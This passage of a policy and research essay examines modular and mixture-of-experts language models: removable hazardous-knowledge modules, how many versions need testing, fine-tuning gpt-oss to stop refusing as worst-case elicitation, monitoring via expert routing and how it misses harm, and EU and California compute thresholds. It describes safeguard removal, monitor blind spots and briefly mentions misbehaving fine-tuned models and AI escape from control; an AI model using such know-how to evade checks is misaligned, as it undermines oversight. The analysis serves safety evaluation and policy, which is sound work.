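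Even this may understate the risk, because the fine-tuning text contained no life-science material. The tests of GRAM and SGTM were harder because they involved training on the removed subject. A control does support the choice of experts. Deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 cut its score by 15 points, while deleting the same number at random cut it by less than 1 point on average.

### Whether developers have the labels

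All these methods need someone to say which text is hazardous. In GRAM's realistic test, the sources supplied the labels, so a paper from a virology collection counted as virology. Such labels cover a whole discipline, most of it harmless, and miss hazardous details that appear elsewhere.

Hazards are harder to label. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it removed more than 8% of the training data. Hazardous sentences also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues for judging tokens instead of whole documents. False alarms do less harm with removable modules than with filtering, because trusted users can still get the knowledge.

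Many large developers already filter their training data, but not necessarily for dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but defers detection of specific types of harm to future training runs.

Absorption may help less with real gaps in labelling than the GRAM test suggests. Roland and colleagues removed labels from half of the data regardless of content, so the unlabelled virology papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual text, such as an informal account of a laboratory technique on a web forum. The virology module may absorb less from text that looks nothing like a virology paper. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring because it used imperfect automatic labels, but its text was all in one style.

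### Whether hazardous subjects come apart

Knowledge that helps someone make a weapon overlaps with knowledge that helps someone make a vaccine, so removing the first also removes some of the second. In REX's experiments on Qwen3.5, excision and clean-up lowered the average score in ten biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9%, while other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. In the cybersecurity experiment, computer science fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. Fine-tuning recovered part of both losses. A hospital that used the public version would lose much of what it wanted from the model.

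Excision seems to cause most of this damage. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% in biology and health after clean-up alone, compared with 68.2% after excision and clean-up. Adding excision removes hazardous knowledge more durably, but also removes more of the neighbouring knowledge.

GRAM has a similar conflict between making knowledge removable and transferring it across domains. In the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a removable topic could change the shared parameters. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics removed. The shared parameters benefit from training on every domain, so some of that benefit is lost when a domain's text cannot change them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible for abilities that overlap heavily.

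A model may also be able to work on a hazardous subject it was not trained on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites an early language model from which researchers could get basic French, although its training data had seemingly contained none. Users can also supply missing knowledge by pasting a technical paper into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models are vulnerable to this and expect the same of SGTM. Removing facts offers little protection if the user has a document containing them and the model still has the skills to apply them.

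### Whether the scores measure danger

The GRAM and SGTM papers measure how well a model predicts text about a subject, and REX mainly uses multiple-choice questions. Neither method directly measures whether a model could help someone cause harm. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than planning an experiment or finding out why it failed. A model that knows fewer facts about cybersecurity may still program well enough to write an attack.

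A low score can also give false reassurance. After clean-up alone, Intern-S2 scored 33.3% on WMDP-Bio, not far above guessing, while its 85.8% on ordinary biology and health questions was almost unchanged. Fine-tuning that included no life science then brought its WMDP-Bio score back to 81.0%, which suggests the clean-up had suppressed the answers more than it had removed the knowledge.

A partial score is also hard to interpret. Qwen3.5's final score of 42.8% retains about 31% of its original margin above guessing. If the remaining knowledge consists of textbook facts, it may be of little use for a weapon, but a few crucial steps might be enough to matter. To find out, experts would need to test whether the public version helps people with realistic tasks, both before and after fine-tuning.

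### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already offers access by capability profile, but its profiles depend on safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain organisations in the United States can use Mythos, through trusted-access programmes.

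The previous versions show how such safeguards can work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a dispatcher that sorts requests by risk as well as by subject. The user may still get an answer, but from a model that Axios describes as unable to complete the most dangerous tasks. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a harmful request that the safeguards missed would reach that stronger model.

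A company that runs its own models gains practical advantages from using safeguards instead of removing hazardous knowledge. It doesn't have to decide before pretraining which subjects are dangerous, and if a filter blocks legitimate biology questions, it can correct the filter without retraining the model. These advantages disappear if the company publishes the parameters or someone steals them.

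Removable modules would help most in that situation. A thief who took only the public version of a GRAM model would not get its virology module, but one who took the complete model would. Modules could also back up the safeguards on a hosted model, and Shilov and colleagues present SGTM as one layer of defence among several. If Fable ran without a virology module, a request that slipped past its filters would reach a model with less knowledge of viruses, while Mythos could keep the module for approved laboratories. Anthropic researchers co-wrote the SGTM and GRAM papers.

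## What has to be evaluated when a model comes in parts

A company that offers one model both with and without a virology module has at least two versions to test, and more if it adds modules or divides the model into specialists. This complicates the premise that narrower models are easier to evaluate. A part may have fewer abilities to check, but users rarely use one part by itself, and its test results may not hold for the combination they do use.

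### Five things to test

Testers could examine any of five units:

- *An expert* can't answer questions by itself, but a tester can record which tokens reach it and what it adds to the hidden state.
- *An expert subset* runs as a smaller model, so it can answer questions.
- *An assembled version* is one particular combination of parts, such as GRAM's core with only the virology module switched on.
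- *A specialist* can answer questions by itself, like any complete model.
- *The whole system* consists of the dispatcher, the models behind it, and any filters and tools around them.

A good result for a small unit does not guarantee a good result for a larger one. An audit of individual experts might find none that responds to weapons chemistry, but the model could still answer questions about it, because each token uses hundreds of experts, many of which serve several unrelated subjects. Subsets can also behave differently once they rejoin the full model, as Wang and colleagues found with a fine-tuned subset of EMO's experts. BAR's mathematics expert did well when paired with the anchor, but the finished model did badly at mathematics when it used only two of its experts for each token.

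A family of specialists can fail even when every specialist passes its own tests, because the dispatcher can pick the wrong one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) also shows that models that testers judge safe individually can enable harm together. Testers therefore need to examine what the whole family can do, as well as what each member can do.

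Conversely, a system may pass because a filter blocks harmful requests that the specialist behind it would have answered. The right unit to test therefore depends on what people can access. Customers of a hosted service can reach only the whole system. Someone who downloads a version has it without the filter and can train it further. A thief who copies the developer's complete model has every module.

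### Counting the versions

If a developer can switch each of $n$ modules on or off independently, the number of possible versions is

$$2^n.$$

Four modules give 16 versions of a model, and 20 modules give 1,048,576. Twenty is realistic, since Roland and colleagues trained small GRAM models with that many. If testing one version took a day, testing all 1,048,576 one after another would take almost 2,900 years.

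A developer can avoid most of this work by promising to deliver only a few versions. A company with one public version and one for approved laboratories has two to test, however many others it could assemble. If the model is hosted, though, a wrong setting could give a user one of the other versions, so the company also has to check the software that decides which modules each user gets.

A tester could also check fewer versions if the modules did not interact. Let $S_0$ be a model's score on some test with both of two modules off, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the scores with one of them on, and $S_{AB}$ the score with both on. The interaction is

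$$I_{AB} = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0.$$

Suppose a model writing analysis software for a virology laboratory succeeds 10% of the time with neither its virology module nor its programming module, 15% with only the virology module, 20% with only the programming module and 60% with both. If the modules' effects added up, the last figure would be 25%, so the interaction adds 35 percentage points. Testing the modules one at a time would miss most of the ability.

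The number of versions a tester needs depends on how far such interactions go:

| Assumption about the modules | Versions to test, 4 modules | Versions to test, 20 modules |
|---|---|---|
| They may interact in any way | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| They interact only in pairs | 11 | 211 |
| They do not interact | 5 | 21 |

It would also help if adding a module never weakened a dangerous ability. The tester could then check the version with the most modules that a group of users may have, and a pass would cover all those with fewer of these modules. This works only for abilities, because refusal may depend on a particular module being present, such as BAR's safety expert. The version with the fewest modules may therefore be the worst at refusing.

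Random sampling is a weaker substitute. If a tester picks 300 of the 1,048,576 versions at random and all of them pass, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all versions are faulty, which could still be more than 10,000.

### Evidence that modules do not interact

The best evidence comes from GRAM, which Roland and colleagues tested with only the virology module on and then with all four modules on. The model predicted virology papers about equally well in both cases, although no training step had used all four modules at once. The researchers have no clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA adapters do.

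This comparison and the main test, which covered the version without modules and the four with a single module, together cover six of the 16 versions, leaving the six pairs and four triples untested. In the experiment with 20 modules, the researchers kept the number of active parameters constant as they added modules, which suggests that they never ran more than one at a time. The experiment therefore shows that one model can learn many separate modules, but not that the modules work together in any combination.

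The separation also depends on how the developer trains the model. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often a random module took part while the core learned from general text. When modules never took part, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, so switching on a module for one topic made the model worse on general stories. When a module always took part, the core came to rely on it, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all modules off. When modules took part some of the time, the ratio was about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on. A tester therefore can't assume that separate modules work independently.

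A larger gap is that all these results measure how well the model predicts text on a single subject. A model could predict virology papers and computer code as well in one version as in another and still show a strong interaction between modules on a task that needs both subjects, like the laboratory software in the example. Roland and colleagues did not test the models on such tasks. They also could not test whether modules change each other's refusals, because the models had not yet had safety training.

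### Training a model to find its limits

Elicitation means testing what people can get a model to do, for example through further training, as well as what it does when asked. It is especially important for models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a serious assessment of such a release has to cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Before then, developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

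Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out such a test for OpenAI before the company released the gpt-oss models, and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two mixture-of-experts models, and tried to make it as capable a specialist as they could, once in biology and once in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

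They first used a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero, and with some tuning the model kept its score on general science questions. For biology, they also trained the model on questions from the field and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

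The biology results show why the training was necessary. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released model would have measured its refusals rather than its knowledge. However, the trained model remained below expert level at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

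Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as their main comparison because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

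In cybersecurity, the training made no clear difference. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and without hints neither it nor o3 completed any of the exercises on a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and that browsing helped in only 4% of cases. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. They extrapolate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

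OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it, though it involved outside groups.

### How far such a test can be trusted

A low score after training shows that one team failed to get more out of the model, but another team might succeed. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. To look for signs of this, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in o4-mini's. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in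 biology. The researchers take this as a hint that adding the missing text back would not bring quick gains.

Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 the same training as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's lead over these downloadable models is probably smaller than it looks, which makes the comparison a cautious one. But they acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release only with earlier ones. Several releases could each add too little to look alarming, yet together reach a dangerous level.

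The method suits specialised models because the tester deliberately does what a customer might do by accident or with bad intentions. It can also reduce the number of tests. If ten specialists come from one base model, a developer can train that base in each dangerous field once and treat the results as a rough ceiling for all ten. The ceiling would not hold for a chemistry specialist, whose own training may have taken it further than the tester's did. The ceiling also covers only ability. Each specialist still needs its own tests of refusal and of misbehaviour in answers to ordinary questions, since fine-tuning can change both unpredictably.

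For a model with removable modules, the tester should start from the version that outsiders will have. The amount of training used in the test also matters. GRAM's recovery test simulated a limited adversary, while Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large budget, so their results are not comparable, even if both tests are called elicitation.

### Watching which experts are active

Tests before release can't cover every request, so developers also monitor models in use. Wang and colleagues suggest that EMO could make monitoring easier, because a developer could look for mismatches between a request and the experts that process it.

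They do not specify how to measure a mismatch, but their analysis of EMO offers a starting point. To compare domains, they averaged the router's scores within each document and then across each domain. A developer could compute the same kind of average for a new request and its answer, $a$, and compare it with the average for the domain that the request seems to belong to, $\bar a_D$:

$$\text{mismatch} = 1 - \cos(a, \bar a_D).$$

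The result is 0 when the request uses experts in the same proportions as its domain usually does, and rises towards 1 as the proportions diverge.

Such a signal might flag a request presented as being for a short story that relies on biomedical experts, or a homework helper for children that starts using experts for gambling. A mismatch could also point to an unreliable answer rather than a harmful one.

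A check based on routing would miss harm that stays within a subject. A question about making a vaccine and a question about making a virus more dangerous can both use the virology experts. Other researchers have found that routing mostly follows the topic of a request and can stay nearly the same when a model stops refusing. A coding model that inserts security flaws would be using its coding experts, as expected. Misbehaviour that arises in the attention layers or in EMO's always-active expert might not affect the routing. The signal would also weaken in an expert subset. If a developer has deleted the biomedical experts, a biomedical request goes to the remaining experts and no longer produces the pattern that would identify it.

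False alarms are a further problem, because many harmless requests span several subjects. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 60% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The monitor would raise about 10,060 alarms a day, and only 60 of them, or 0.6%, would be real. Its flags could still help select conversations for a more intensive check.

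Wang and colleagues propose monitoring as future work and report no test of it. A first test would not be hard, since they have released both EMO and a standard model trained on the same data. Researchers could feed both models texts with known mismatches and count how many the routing reveals. They should also run an ordinary text classifier on the same requests and answers and compare the results. If the classifier finds the same cases, a developer gains little from monitoring the routing.

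### What European law counts as a model

Legislators also have difficulty deciding what the unit is. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

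The criterion is only an indication. In the Commission's examples, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech or only plays chess. Most specialists adapted from a general model would probably still count as general-purpose, because they keep many abilities outside their field. Even within its field, a legal or medical language model can usually summarise, translate, explain and advise.

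All providers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. Providers can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

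Safeguards don't take a model out of the class, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The guidelines don't cover removable modules. A provider could argue that a public version without a virology module lacks the ability altogether, rather than having it behind a filter. That argument would be weaker if the company still used the complete model.

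The Commission also treats everything that a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. The 16 versions of a GRAM model with four modules would therefore legally be one model. If a model has systemic risk, its provider has to assess the risks continuously, but the guidelines do not settle how many of the 16 versions the provider has to test.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further advantage under these rules. The thresholds count the operations used in training, and a token uses only the active parameters. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. A model with the dimensions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about

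$$6 \times (22 \times 10^9) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A dense model with the same 235 billion parameters and the same training text would need about $4.2 \times 10^{25}$, well above it. Developers can make a model more capable by adding inactive experts, and this hardly changes the count.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

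Different rules apply when one company modifies another's model. In principle, the European Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

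If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, but a modifier that passes the test with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that class.

When training updates the same model in the same way, the computation grows in proportion to the amount of text. To reach the rule's threshold, a hospital would therefore have to train a model on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach this level and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

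The one-third rule is a poor match for the ways specialising can make a model less safe. Training on about 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects, and that is a tiny fraction of the training needed to meet the rule's threshold. Deleting three-quarters of a model's experts needs hardly any training, although it could remove much of the model's ability to refuse. Because the rule is only an indicative criterion, the underlying principle might still cover such a change if it significantly altered the model's risk. But a company that relied on the rule alone would conclude that it had no new duties.

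### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" is one that was trained on a broad data set using more than $10^{26}$ operations, was designed for general output, and is adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

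The law addresses catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to a billion dollars in damage. The term also covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous wrongdoing such as cyberattacks, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

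A specialist trained only on a narrow collection of text might fall outside the definition because its data set isn't broad. It would be harder for a developer to argue this about a specialist adapted from a generalist, because the original model was trained on broad data.

### Ten specialists and one generalist

The effect of these thresholds depends on how a developer divides the training. Suppose one company trains a generalist with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and another trains ten specialists from scratch with $3 \times 10^{24}$ each.

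Under the European rules, the generalist's training compute is above $10^{25}$, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk and its provider has to evaluate it. Each specialist is between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$, so its provider has only the basic duties, if the model counts as general-purpose. Neither company's models reach California's threshold. If both companies used ten times as much compute, the generalist would be a frontier model in California at $3 \times 10^{26}$, while the specialists would still be below the threshold at $3 \times 10^{25}$ each.

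A specialist's lower operation count does not necessarily mean it is less dangerous in its own subject. If the generalist's developer divided its training evenly over the same ten fields, the generalist and the virology specialist each received $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations of training in virology, although the specialist lacks whatever the generalist learned from the other nine fields. The European Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities.

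A shared base changes the result. When a model starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the computation that produced those weights. Let $B$ be the operations spent on the base and $A$ those spent on adapting each specialist. Each specialist then counts as

$$C_{\text{specialist}} = B + A.$$

Suppose the second company uses $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a base model and $10^{24}$ to train each of the ten specialists. The total is still $3 \times 10^{25}$, but every specialist now counts as $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the European threshold.

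| How the company spends $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations | Count for each model | Above the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ | Above California's threshold of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
| Ten specialists from scratch | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |
| Ten specialists from a shared base | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
| Ten specialists from scratch, merged into one model | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |

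With this total, all ten specialists exceed the threshold once the base takes up more than about 26% of the computation. In the largest experiment by Seto and colleagues, the shared phase took 47% of the training tokens. All ten specialists in a family built in line with the evidence on transfer would therefore probably exceed the threshold. Since all ten would come from one pretraining run by one provider, the Commission would presumably treat them as versions of a single model.

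The outcome is different if other companies do the adapting. Adding $10^{24}$ operations to a base of $2 \times 10^{25}$ is a modification of 5%, far below a third. The base's developer remains responsible for a model with systemic risk, but by the practical test none of the ten companies becomes a provider. The base's developer can't be expected to test ten specialists it has never seen, so these rules may leave nobody with a duty, as a model provider, to check whether the specialists still refuse.

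The last row of the table follows from a rule that merging models adds up their computation, so ten specialists behind a dispatcher can be below the threshold while the same ten merged into a mixture of experts are above it. With distillation, a company trains small specialists on a large model's answers. It must count the computation used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the computation that trained the large model. Ten distilled specialists could thus stay below the threshold even if the large model is above it. If the same company made the large model, the Commission's definition of a model might still be broad enough to cover it and the specialists together, but the guidelines leave this unclear.

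In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature anticipated part of the problem, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further laws.
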